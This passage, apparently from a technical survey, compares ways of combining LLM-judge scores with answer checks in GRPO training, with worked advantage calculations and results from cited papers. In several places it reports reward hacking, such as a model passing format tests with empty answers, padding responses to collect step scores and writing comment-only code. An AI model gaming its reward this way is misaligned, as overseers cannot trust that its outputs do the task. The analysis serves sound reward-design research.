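This is much weaker than a gate. In the mixed group, the right answers average 0.65 and the wrong ones 0.5, so γ is 1 and C keeps all its judge credit, even though the judge rates it above B. If the right answers averaged 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.8, γ would be 0.67. Because grades stay between 0 and 1, γ can't fall below 0.37. The decay over time also stops at 0.37, so the judge still has at least 14% of its original weight at the end of training. An all-wrong group has no μ_c to compare, and neither factor would help there anyway, because both cancel just as w does under addition.

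The trust weight helps when the judge is wrong about a group on average, but not when a group contains a single persuasive wrong answer among weak ones. Fan and colleagues report that removing the weight lowered the score on all seven of their benchmarks, and that with the decay removed as well, the model scored below answer-only training on five.

### When the judge can cancel a right answer

In a one-way gate, the check can cancel the judge's credit but the judge can't cancel the check's. Some designs work in both directions.

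Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, multiply three scores for a model that answers questions about images:

r = 0.9 × (J × T × A) + 0.1 × format.

A is the correctness of the answer. J is 1 if the model chose correctly between reasoning at length and answering directly, according to a label of the question's complexity, and 0 otherwise. T is the average of three yes-or-no verdicts from Gemini, Google's language model, on whether the reasoning is logical, whether the facts support it, and whether the answer follows from it. Shu and colleagues compare the product of A, J and T to a logical AND, but averaging the verdicts makes T more lenient. When J is 1, a right answer that fails two of the three verdicts still gets a third of the product's full value. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, a zero for J or T removes everything except the format credit.

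In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) base half the reward on the final answer and half on a rubric of about seven criteria per question, and they let the judge veto the whole reward. Some rubrics list pitfalls, which are common mistakes or false claims about the image. If the judge confirms that a response contains one, the response loses both its answer credit and its rubric credit. A wrong answer that avoids the pitfalls can still earn up to half the full reward, so the veto doesn't replace a gate on correctness. A judge call that still fails after retries doesn't trigger the veto.

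A reward model can also act as a threshold. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant for more than 200 internal applications at one company. To improve its instruction following, they rewarded responses that passed programs testing constraints such as layout or length. The model learned to pass these tests with empty answers. One prompt asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five does, and required an acrostic on the word "EXAMPLE". The model wrote only the seven letters, each on its own line.

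Tsymboi and colleagues' revised reward starts from the programs' score V and adds a correction from a reward model. A response with V above zero gets V + 1 if its reward-model score S is higher than a threshold for that prompt, and V − 0.5 if it is not. If V is zero or less, S has no effect. The threshold is the average reward-model score of eight responses to the same prompt from a much larger model. They also tried thresholds based on reference answers and on their own model before reinforcement learning, but the larger model's average worked best.

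If V is 1 for a full pass, a passing response below the quality threshold earns 0.5, which is more than a failed one earns. But good and poor passes differ by 1.5, which is more than the gap between passing and failing. In a group with one good pass, one poor pass and two failures, the poor pass gets an advantage of −0.15. If V can be a fraction, a response that meets 30% of its constraints and falls below the threshold scores −0.2, lower than one that meets none.

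The designs differ most in what they pay at the extremes.

| Rule | Wrong answer | Right answer, worst judgment | Right answer, best judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate, b = 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues, correct format | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.21 |
| Fan and colleagues, start of training | 0 to α | 1 | 1 + α |
| Shu and colleagues, correct format | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Tian and colleagues, without format | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
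| Tsymboi and colleagues, V = 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The middle column shows how a judge's mistake can affect the update. Suppose the judge wrongly gives A, the best response in the mixed group, a score of zero. Under the one-way gate with b = 0.6, A's advantage falls from +1.22 to +0.75, so the update still reinforces it. If the judge can cancel the whole reward, A gets −0.58, the same as the two wrong answers. On a hard problem with one right answer among 16, the one-way gate still gives that answer +3.87 because the judge score has no effect there. A mistaken veto reduces every reward in the group to zero, so the only right answer is not reinforced.

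False vetoes also add up across criteria. If a rubric has two pitfalls and the judge falsely reports each one 5% of the time, independently, about 10% of flawless responses lose all credit.

Whether the judge should be able to veto answers that pass the check depends on how often the check passes answers that don't deserve it. Suppose the judge catches 90% of undeserving answers and wrongly cancels 5% of good ones. If half of the answers that pass the check are undeserving, 95% of the cancellations are justified. If only one in 20 is undeserving, about half of the cancellations hit good answers. Tsymboi and colleagues had a strong reason to penalise responses that passed, since their programs tested the form of a response and not whether it answered the question. A veto has less to correct when the check is an exact match on a mathematical result, although faulty reasoning behind right answers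 can be common on hard problems. In that case, the one-way gate already gives a badly reasoned answer less reward than a well-reasoned one, without treating the judge's verdict as final.

### Gates made of rubric criteria

When a question has no single exact answer, the rubric itself can serve as the gate. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images, labeling each criterion as essential or additional. A response earns nothing if any essential score is below 0.5, or if two or more essential scores are at least 0.5 but below 1. Otherwise, it earns the weighted sum of its criterion scores.

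In the sodium bicarbonate example, the response with the excessive dose scored 0.32 under a plain weighted sum. It would score zero under this gate because the recommended dose is an essential criterion.

Yu and colleagues use a program instead of a judge to score criteria where they can. If a criterion concerns a value, such as a number, a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts that value from the response and an ordinary program compares it with the target. The model never sees the target, so it can't copy it. They also don't allow the model to decide whether a complicated statement is true and the program to check only for "true", because the score would still depend on a judge's opinion. For criteria that need interpretation, a judge reads the response and a written reference and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

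Whether a response passes the gate can depend on the other responses in its group, because the method first stretches each criterion's scores within the group to make small differences count for more. Suppose the dividing line for this stretching is 0.5 and four responses score 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40 on an essential criterion. The 0.60 becomes 0.36, and that response fails the gate. If the lowest score had been 0.55 instead of 0.40, the 0.60 would have become 0.56, and the response could have passed. If the four scores were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the formula would raise the highest to exactly 0.5, which counts as partial, so a response that failed the criterion could still pass the gate.

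For the criteria that need interpretation, the gate is only as reliable as the judge. A judge's error here decides whether a response gets any reward, whereas with an answer check it only changes how much reward a right answer gets. The reward model that Yu and colleagues trained to apply these rubrics agreed with their reference labels on 95.0% of criteria, but those labels were the median verdicts of several stronger models, not human judgments. If the reward model errs 5% of the time in either direction, independently for each criterion, a response that fails one essential criterion and meets the others has nearly a 5% chance of passing. A response that meets three essential criteria has a 14% chance of getting no reward. Adding essential criteria therefore blocks more good responses without making any single failure easier to detect.

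These error rates can also change during training, because the model learns to write whatever the judge wrongly accepts. The judge that gave a perfect score to the response missing the Boltzmann derivation would also have let it through the gate. If an essential criterion had required the final formula, and a program had compared it to the reference, the response would have earned no credit unless it contained the formula.

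## Using the judge only to separate right answers

Tie-breaking ranks every right answer above every wrong one and leaves the judge only the order among the right ones. The simplest version adds a small bonus to the reward for correctness:

r = c(1 + εq),

where ε might be 0.01 or 0.1. This is a hard gate with a high base reward, b = 1/(1 + ε), so ε = 0.1 corresponds to b = 0.91.

The hard gate's bound on b therefore applies here too. If ε is at most 1/(G − 2), every right answer in a group with at least one wrong answer has an advantage of zero or more. This limit is 0.17 for groups of eight and 0.07 for groups of 16.

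Another version, in *From Absolute to Relative* (2026), starts from a reward model's ranking, moves right answers above wrong ones, and then puts shorter right answers first. The reward model's order remains only among right answers of similar length. Using ranks alone as rewards can still give some right answers negative advantages. If 15 of 16 answers are right, the seven lowest-ranked right answers fall below the group mean.

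### When every answer is right

When every response in a group is correct, the three combination rules give different rewards but the same advantages. The four responses in the earlier example had judge scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84.

| Rule | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, w = 0.3 | 0.970, 0.964, 0.958, 0.952 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Hard gate, b = 0.6 | 0.960, 0.952, 0.944, 0.936 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
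| Tie-breaking, ε = 0.01 | 1.0090, 1.0088, 1.0086, 1.0084 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

When every response in a group is correct (c = 1), each rule adds a constant to a positive multiple of q. The constant and the multiplier both cancel, just as w cancels when the addition rule is applied to a group of all wrong answers. The choice of rule therefore matters only in groups with at least one wrong answer.

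Shrinking the bonus doesn't help here either. The normalisation code behind *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which uses the G − 1 divisor and the usual small constant, gives the best response an advantage of +1.16 at ε = 0.01 and +1.12 at ε = 0.001.

The response that scored 0.84 is correct, and the judge rates it almost as highly as the best one. But the update pushes it down harder than it would push down a wrong answer in an evenly split group, which gets −1.

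The judge's influence also appears suddenly, once every response in a group is right. With ε = 0.01, suppose the first three responses are right and the fourth is wrong. Each right response then gets an advantage of about +0.58. If the fourth becomes right with a score of 0.84, the third response's advantage drops from +0.58 to −0.45, although neither its text nor its score has changed. Groups with only right responses become more common as the model improves, and at a pass rate of 0.98 they make up 85% of groups of eight.

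Dividing by the standard deviation causes no such trouble when the answer check is the only reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that in groups of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation of the 1-or-0 rewards stays between 0.33 and 0.5, so the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. The standard deviation of judge scores doesn't have this lower limit.

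### Judge noise becomes a full-sized update

Suppose a group contains eight equally good right answers, the rubric has seven equally weighted criteria, and the judge reverses 1% of its verdicts at random. At least one reversal occurs in 43% of such groups. If one answer loses credit for a criterion it met and the judge makes no other mistake, that answer gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each.

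An error rate of 1% is realistic. When Xie and colleagues had their judge grade ten solutions ten times each, its repeated verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time. The judge agreed with human annotators on only 89.3% of 664 verdicts, so most of its disagreements with people were probably consistent rather than random. Consistent errors do more harm in training because random errors partly cancel across groups, while a judge that prefers, for example, longer explanations pushes the model toward them on every problem the model has solved.

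*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with this normalisation, the minimum noise in a problem's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the effect in image generation, where reward models score similar images almost identically. It calls the result an "illusory advantage".

According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation helps when score differences are reliable and hurts when they are small and noisy. In the paper's tests with a reward model and no answer check, removing the division improved the quality and diversity of responses. The division is most likely to hurt when every answer in a group is right and the judge's scores are nearly equal.

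### What the remedies do to the example

The table applies several remedies to the all-right group with ε = 0.1.

| Remedy | Advantages |
|---|---|
| None | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Skip the group if the judge scores' standard deviation is below 0.05 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Divide by at least 0.05 | +0.60, +0.20, −0.20, −0.60 |
| Don't divide | +0.003, +0.001, −0.001, −0.003 |
| Normalise separately, with a judge weight of 0.1 | +0.13, +0.04, −0.04, −0.13 |
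| Add one dummy response with zero reward | +0.51, +0.50, +0.50, +0.49 |
| Round grades to the nearest 0.1 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Count wins in pairwise comparisons | unchanged if the order holds, 0 if every pair ties |

A minimum spread, which StructReward also uses, is the most direct remedy. The threshold should apply to the judge scores, not the rewards, because the spread of the rewards also depends on ε. For a rubric with seven equal criteria and a group of eight, one differing verdict gives a standard deviation of 0.047, so a threshold of 0.05 skips groups in which only one verdict differs. A group just above the threshold still gets full-sized advantages, but using 0.05 as the smallest allowed divisor avoids that jump.

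Judge scores also cluster because good responses meet most of the criteria. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) shift weight during training to the criteria that currently separate the model's responses. Their method beat fixed weights in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. It widens real differences, but it could also add weight to a criterion that separates responses only because the judge applies it inconsistently.

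Removing the division makes the judge's effect proportional to ε, just as it makes the effect proportional to w in all-wrong groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes this as the main difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. DAPO's filter removes all-right groups only if it tests c rather than the total reward.

The dummy response comes from a derivation in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), which adds zero-reward samples to groups where every answer is right and only the answer check sets the reward. If the reward also includes a judge bonus, the dummy keeps the standard deviation large, so all four right answers get almost equal advantages. Adding more dummies raises these advantages further, but the paper reports that larger advantages don't improve performance.

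Coarser grades can make the problem worse. Rounding turns 0.84 into 0.8 and the other three scores into 0.9, which creates a gap of 0.1 between answers that were 0.02 apart. If all four scores had rounded to the same value, the group would have had no effect.

Pairwise comparison addresses a different problem, in which the judge can tell two responses apart but gives them the same grade. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs tied. GPT-5 then compared 3,662 tied pairs in which one response was better according to the reference. It chose a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. But when two answers are equally good, a judge that picks a winner anyway adds noise, so the prompt should allow ties.

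Win counts also depend on the other responses in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found, for one reward of this kind, that dividing by the standard deviation changed the answer probabilities that training settles on by up to 0.19. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of compute, since a group of 16 needs 120 comparisons.

A second judge can detect some unreliable grades. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) gives a response the group's mean reward, and so zero advantage, when two judges' grades differ by more than a set threshold, here 30% of the scale. On medical questions, averaging two judges' grades scored 0.307, below the best single judge's 0.339. Dropping the roughly 5% of responses with the largest disagreements raised the score to 0.347. But this threshold is too high to catch differences of 0.02.

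### Separate normalisation in GDPO

*GDPO*, from NVIDIA, addresses a related loss of information. Suppose two responses in a group are scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and one response earns neither. Ordinary GRPO gives the other response +0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately and then adding the results gives +0.71 for one reward and +1.41 for both.

A low judge weight therefore takes effect in groups where every answer is right, as it does in groups where every answer is wrong. To use the judge only to break ties between right answers, the run must still set the judge score of wrong answers to zero before normalising, or they keep their judge credit. GDPO's last step normalises across the batch, which can largely cancel the weight again if nearly every group has only right answers.

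*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the setting for separate normalisation in TRL, an open-source training library: `multi_objective_aggregation="normalize_then_sum"`.

The NVIDIA team first tested the method on tool calling, with one reward for a correct call and one for the required format. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the correct format in 80.7% of responses with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With the division removed from GRPO, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never used the correct format.

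That last result shows a risk in the simplest remedy. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward only from 0 to 1. With the division, the model could still learn the format at full strength from a group whose calls were all equally good or bad. Without it, that signal was probably too weak. Amplifying a small reward difference therefore helps when the difference reflects a real requirement, as it does with a format check. A difference of 0.02 in a judge's grade often doesn't reflect one.

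In a second experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model first learned to stay within the limit, at the expense of accuracy. Reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME, a competition benchmark, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The team then added a gate that gave the length reward only for right answers.

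| Training | AIME accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for all answers | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for all answers | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for right answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for right answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last combination beat the untrained model's accuracy. The gate raised accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO, but more responses exceeded the limit. With the gate, changing the length reward's weight also had a more predictable effect. This experiment supports gating a reward that is easy to earn, but it doesn't test a judge, because the length reward depends on token count and not on how persuasive an answer is.

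*Two is better than one* (2026) also found separate normalisation more stable, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without reference answers. Accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation but gradually fell without it.

### Using judge scores to select responses

The judge can also choose which responses enter the update. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, developed a method called PROF that works in this way. It samples more responses than it needs, scores their steps with a process reward model, and keeps a subset:

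1. It separates right answers from wrong ones and keeps as equal a number of each as possible.
2. Among right answers, it keeps those with the highest average step scores. It discards answers with only one step or with too many.
3. Among wrong answers, one version (PROF-POS) keeps a random selection and another (PROF-BOTH) keeps those with the lowest step scores.
4. It computes advantages for the remaining responses from the answer check alone.

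Suppose 12 of 16 responses are right and PROF keeps eight. The four right answers with the best judge scores each get an advantage of +1, and the four wrong answers each get −1. The other eight right answers don't affect the update, so they are neither reinforced nor penalized. If every response in a group is right, the kept responses all have the same reward and their advantages are zero. PROF therefore avoids amplifying judge noise in these groups, but the model learns nothing from them.

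Ye and colleagues compared PROF with addition, which they call blending, and with training on the answer check alone. The table shows each method's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Answer check | Addition | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

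Adding step scores to the answer check did worse than the answer check alone for all three models. Responses grew long and repetitive as the models learned to collect step scores. PROF-POS beat the answer check every time, but PROF-BOTH lost to it on LLaMA. PROF did worst when it ranked right and wrong answers together, probably because wrong answers often contain many correct steps.

The selection is far from precise. In a sample of 2,000 responses from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, Claude, Anthropic's language model, found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of the right answers. Removing the lower-scored half of the right answers eliminated 65.9% of the flawed ones, while random removal would eliminate 50% on average. About 18% of the remaining right answers were still flawed. Claude found flaws in 6% of the right answers from the model trained with PROF and 8% of those from the model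 given answer-only training.

PROF has to generate and score extra responses, but discarding half of the samples saves some training computation. Ye and colleagues report that PROF still scores almost two points higher than answer-only training when both use the same estimated amount of computation.

Other methods keep the scores in the reward but compare them only among right answers or among wrong answers. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) centres step scores within each group, and *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) also ranks the wrong answers.

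### Crediting individual steps

A single grade for a response reinforces or discourages all its steps together. Xie and colleagues' Step-wise Rubric Rewards gives each step its own credit. The model writes its solution in numbered steps, and a judge decides whether the response meets each rubric criterion and which step the criterion concerns. The method adds up the credit for each step, compares the total with the totals for the same-numbered step in the other responses, and divides by the standard deviation. It then adds the result to the response's ordinary outcome advantage only for the tokens in that step.

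Suppose a criterion is worth 0.16 and only one of four responses meets it. The judge places that success in step 2 and the other three responses' failures in step 2 as well. With no other credit in that step, the response that meets the criterion gets +1.73 there and the other three get −0.58. If that response's final answer is wrong and two of the four answers are right, its outcome advantage is −1. Its step 2 then gets +0.73 overall, while its steps with no rubric adjustment get −1.

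Wrong answers can earn rubric credit under this method, so the rubric does more than break ties. Xie and colleagues argue that normalising the two parts separately stops a response from gaining by gaming the rubric. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because in a group of eight a step's rubric part can reach +2.65, which more than outweighs an outcome advantage of −1. In their sample of 100 solutions, however, the judge's verdicts followed correctness closely. Right solutions met 74.2% of the criteria for recommended steps, and wrong ones met 24.7%. Credit for persuasive wrong answers may therefore have been uncommon.

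Xie and colleagues trained two models with rubrics for about 16,500 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks.

| Training | 8B model, average accuracy | 32B model, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| GRPO, answer check | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| DAPO, answer check | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| One rubric score per response | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Step-wise rubric rewards | 72.5% | 75.8% |

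Most of the 3.6-point gain over a single rubric score on the smaller model seems to come from assigning credit by step. When Xie and colleagues merged outcome and rubric credit into one score but still assigned it by step, accuracy was 72.1%, half a point lower than with the full method. Without normalisation across responses, accuracy fell to 56.8%. Criteria that every response met still earned credit, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one long step.

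The evidence on reasoning quality is encouraging but comes from a small test. On 30 problems from AIME 2025, the step-wise model gave 14 right answers, all with correct steps. The model trained on one rubric score per response gave 12 right answers in 29 usable solutions, and two of those answers had a faulty step. In a larger sample of 960 responses per model, step-wise credit reduced the share with repeated restarts or self-corrections from 48.1% to 26.5%.

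The gains were smaller in programming. Step-wise credit beat a single rubric score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on four benchmarks, and on one of them DAPO with unit tests alone beat both. None of the three design ablations limited step credit to right answers, so the results don't show how much of the gain depends on rewarding good steps in failed solutions.

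## Trainings that compared the rules: does the gate stop persuasive wrong answers?

The claim that a gate stops persuasive wrong answers can mean three things. The first is that a wrong answer earns nothing from the judge, which is true by construction whenever the answer check is right. The second is that the trained model gets more answers right, which can be tested only by comparing training runs. The third is that the model's remaining wrong answers become less persuasive. The gate doesn't guarantee this, because the same model writes both right and wrong answers, and it may carry a style rewarded in right answers over to wrong ones.

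Most of the evidence is about accuracy. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compared addition, a soft gate and a hard gate while training a model to write programs. (This is not the Fan behind SophiaVL-R1's trust weight.) *H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) compared the same three rules on mathematical proofs. Shu and colleagues tested their product of scores against a sum. A study of a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images, and can write code to crop or rotate them, compared several gated scores with the answer check alone. *Rubric as Reward*, a 2026 study of logical reasoning (not Gunjal and colleagues' similarly titled paper), compared five ways of building a reward from criteria.

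The table lists each training's scores in percent, from worst to best.

| Training | Scores | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, code, 500 steps | addition, soft gate, hard gate (curves only) | accuracy |
| Fan and colleagues, code, 1,600 steps | answer check alone 54.9, hard gate 58.5 | accuracy, without addition |
| Tu and colleagues, proofs | addition 39.13, soft gate 41.30, hard gate 45.65 | accuracy, and judge scores of wrong answers |
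| Image model, seven benchmarks | gated reasoning grade 62.91, answer check alone 63.59, gated code score 64.54, gated consistency verdict 65.68 | accuracy, without addition |
| Shu and colleagues, MathVision | addition 46.1, answer check alone 47.3, product 49.4 | accuracy |
| Shu and colleagues, LogicVista | addition 60.7, answer check alone 61.4, product 63.8 | accuracy |
| Shu and colleagues, MMMU | addition 63.8, product 66.1 | accuracy |
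| *Rubric as Reward*, logic | baseline 45.2, best of five rewards 51.8 | accuracy, by type of criterion |

Gating beat addition in all three trainings that compared them. The margins are small, though, and the comparisons differ in more than the gate.

### Programs checked by unit tests

ReCode's judge is a reward model that grades the reasoning a model writes before its program. For the judge's training data, a larger language model wrote reasoning for coding problems, then produced improved versions and versions with a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error or a missing step. The reward model learned to score the better version of each pair higher.

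Fan and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model for 500 steps under each rule. All three rules gave one point for the right format and one for passing every test. Addition also gave every response its full process reward, from 0 to 1, so w equals 0.5. The soft gate multiplied the process reward by the share of tests passed.

Under addition, the process reward neared 1.0 within 50 steps while results on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems, stagnated. In the film-trailer training, the process reward also rose without better results. The soft gate did better than addition, and the hard gate did best.

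With w at 0.5, a wrong program can't score higher than a right one, so the harm more likely came from groups with few or no right programs, where the process reward determines which wrong programs training reinforces.

Another test in the paper suggests that the judge's grades carry little useful information in those groups. GPT-4o-mini graded the reasoning behind 33,146 solutions whose code followed the stated plan. It found the reasoning flawless in 38.3% of solutions that passed their tests and 33.6% of those that failed. Fan and colleagues call this a strong statistical dependence, but the correlation is only 0.04, and in a sample this large even a tiny difference is statistically significant. A bonus for flawless reasoning would go to failed programs almost as often as to successful ones.

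Some of the failures may be sound plans with a slip in the code, such as a missing import. Two authors checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 91, so misjudged reasoning probably doesn't account for all the failures. ReCode's own reward model is a fairly weak judge. It chose the better reasoning in 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

Under the hard gate, the process reward rose slowly and stayed moderate, which Fan and colleagues take as confirmation that the gate prevents inflated scores. But if their curve plots the reward after gating, every wrong program counts as zero, and the average can't exceed the share of programs that pass. Wrong programs could then have reasoning scores close to 1 without raising the curve.

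The longer training, of 1,600 steps, compared the hard gate with the answer check alone. The model trained with the gate averaged 58.5 across nine scores, against 54.9 for the model trained without it. Three of the nine scores are for LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard problems, and their percentages correspond to 46 of 166 problems solved with the gate and 39 without it. Each difficulty level makes up a ninth of the average, so those seven extra problems account for nearly half of the 3.6-point gain. The other six scores also rose, by between 0.3 and 5 points.

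Two more training runs gave similar results. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 60 of the 166 problems with the gated reward and 54 without it. In mathematics, the gated reward raised the average on three benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%, mostly because of two more correct answers on AIME. The gains are less likely to be due to chance because they all go in the same direction, but they are evidence only that a gated judge is better than no judge.

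The choice of judge still matters when a hard gate is used. Fan and colleagues got worse results over 500 steps when they kept the gate but replaced their reward model with Skywork-Reward, a general-purpose one.

### Three proofs out of 46

Tu and colleagues built a set of 151 exam problems, each with a definition of a new mathematical concept and three questions of increasing difficulty, the last of which usually requires a proof. They trained on 105 problems and tested on the other 46. The training prompts also included worked solutions to the two easier questions, but the test prompts did not.

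The hard gate's 45.65% is 21 of the 46 problems, the soft gate's 41.30% is 19, and addition's 39.13% is 18, so the widest gap is three problems. The hard-gate figure is the average of three runs, which solved 20, 21 and 22 problems.

The hard gate's settings mattered as much as the gate itself. Tu and colleagues tried nine combinations of the base reward and the process score needed for full marks, and the best scored 45.65%. The other eight averaged 41.6%, about the same as the soft gate, and three scored below it. The result is weak evidence for gating in general because the hard gate's score came from its best setting.

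The comparison is easier to interpret because each group had only two responses. After division by the standard deviation, the better response got +1 and the other −1, however close their rewards were. The judge gave each proof a process score from 1 to 5, and its instructions capped wrong proofs at 3. If addition used the same weights as the hard gate, a right proof received at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.3, so the right proof ranked higher under either rule. When both proofs were right, the two rules also ranked them the same way.

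The hard gate and addition therefore differed only when both proofs were wrong. The model learned nothing from such a pair under the hard gate, while addition reinforced the proof that the judge preferred. At a pass rate of 0.3, both proofs are wrong in 49% of pairs. The experiment mainly tests whether a judge's ranking of two wrong proofs is worth learning from, and the small difference in the results suggests that it isn't.

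The gate here is a language model, o3-mini, rather than an automatic check. In both training and testing, it decides whether each proof is right by comparing it with a human solution, so a persuasive wrong proof could pass the gate and then count as a success in the test. In a blind check of 20 random responses, the authors agreed with 19 of o3-mini's verdicts. But when they had two other models regrade responses from their main experiment, the number of proofs judged right in a set of 46 fell by as many as three, which is as large as the difference between the gates.

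Tu and colleagues also report a "reward-hacking rate", the share of wrong answers with a process score of 3 or more. It was 34.2% with addition, 18.7% with the soft gate and 0% with the hard gate. The zero doesn't fit the paper's other figures, so these rates may not be good evidence that gating makes wrong answers less persuasive.

The mean process score of the hard-gated model was 3.89 over all test responses. If no wrong proof had scored 3 or more, the mean could have been at most

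0.4565 × 5 + 0.5435 × 2 = 3.37.

With wrong proofs capped at 3, a mean of 3.89 is possible only if at least 95% of them score exactly 3. The "hacking rate" on those responses would then be at least 95%, not zero. The zero may describe scores after the gate had removed all credit for wrong answers, in which case it simply follows from the rule.

The judge also contributed little to the paper's large overall gains, which came mostly from the relevant hints. In a control that kept the gated reward but paired each problem with another problem's hints, the models solved at most about one more test problem than with ordinary training.

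### A gated score that lowered accuracy

The image model's reward counted a judge score only when the answer was right. The developers tried three such scores, one at a time, and accuracy still fell with one of them. A right answer earned 1 + 0.5q, where q was the judge score from 0 to 1, and every response, right or wrong, could earn another half point for its format.

For the first, a 72-billion-parameter model read the whole reasoning and graded its logic and the quality of the text. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 63.59% to 62.91%. Accuracy fell on four, stayed the same on one and rose on two. The developers concluded that this grade was highly subjective and easy to exploit.

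For another score, the same judge read only the end of the reasoning and the answer, and checked whether they agreed. That raised the average to 65.68%. The third score was the share of the model's code that ran without errors, so it needed no judge. It raised the average to 64.54%, but the model wrote more code than it needed, including blocks that contained only comments.

The 0.7-point fall could be chance, so it doesn't show that gated grades do harm, but it does contradict the idea that a judge score must help once wrong answers can't receive it. The reasoning grade and the consistency verdict used the same judge and gate, so the 2.8-point difference between them came either from what the developers asked the judge to assess or from chance.

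A gate can reward a habit that makes the model less accurate. Suppose some way of writing raises a right answer's judge score from 0.4 to 0.9 but also causes more mistakes. With b = 0.6, a right answer's reward rises from 0.76 to 0.96, so the average reward increases as long as the pass rate stays above 79% (0.76/0.96) of its old value. A model that was right half the time could drop to 40% accuracy and still earn a higher average reward.

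The judge's share of the reward determines how large this loss can get. With the image model's formula, the same habit would raise the average reward until the pass rate fell from 50% to about 41%. With tie-breaking, the limit is about 48% at ε = 0.1 and 49.8% at ε = 0.01. These figures use average rewards, not divided by the standard deviation.

### Products, separate criteria and citations

Shu and colleagues' comparison shows a larger and more consistent advantage for gating, but their gate does several things at once. It multiplies three scores, for the answer, the reasoning and the decision whether to reason at length, and they compared it with a plain average of the three.

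That average gives correctness a weight of one third, so a wrong answer with full marks on the other two scores gets 0.67, while a right answer with zero on both gets 0.33. The discussion of addition set the condition that correctness should count for more than half, so this test compares the product with an unusually poor sum. The product can also cancel a right answer's reward, so the gain of 2.3 to 3.3 points could come from withholding credit from wrong answers, from withholding it from badly reasoned right ones, or from the decision score.

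Adding a judge score can be worse than having no judge. Training on the sum of the judge score and the answer check did worse than training on the answer check alone on the two benchmarks where all three results exist, and Ye and colleagues found the same with step scores.

Shu and colleagues also ran a test that changed only the format of the judge's grades. Yes-or-no verdicts beat grades on a continuous scale by 2.1 points on MathVision, 4.4 on LogicVista and 3.3 on MMMU, so the format mattered about as much as the choice between a product and a sum. Replacing their usual judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an open 32-billion-parameter model lowered scores by about a point on each benchmark.

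*Rubric as Reward* used a five-part rubric to train a 3-billion-parameter model on logic problems. Programs could check three of the criteria: the answer, the format, and the validity of each step, tested with the automatic logic solver Z3. The other two, whether the reasoning used the premises and whether it was complete, needed judgment. Scoring the machine-checkable criteria separately gave the best accuracy, 51.8% on 166 hard problems. Combining the same checks into one score did worse.

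This comparison is about how to choose and group criteria, so it doesn't settle whether a judge score needs a gate. It shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to persuasiveness. Models with nearly equal accuracy differed substantially in the quality of their reasoning. Training raised scores on the machine-checkable criteria but lowered them on the judged ones. The study's term for this is "optimization tax".

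Search agents need judged criteria more than mathematics models do, because a correct answer may rest on sources that don't support it. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains such agents with C-GRPO, a version of GRPO with a hard gate on a citation-aware rubric reward. This design is meant to keep correct answers as the main goal while encouraging more complete, evidence-based reasoning.

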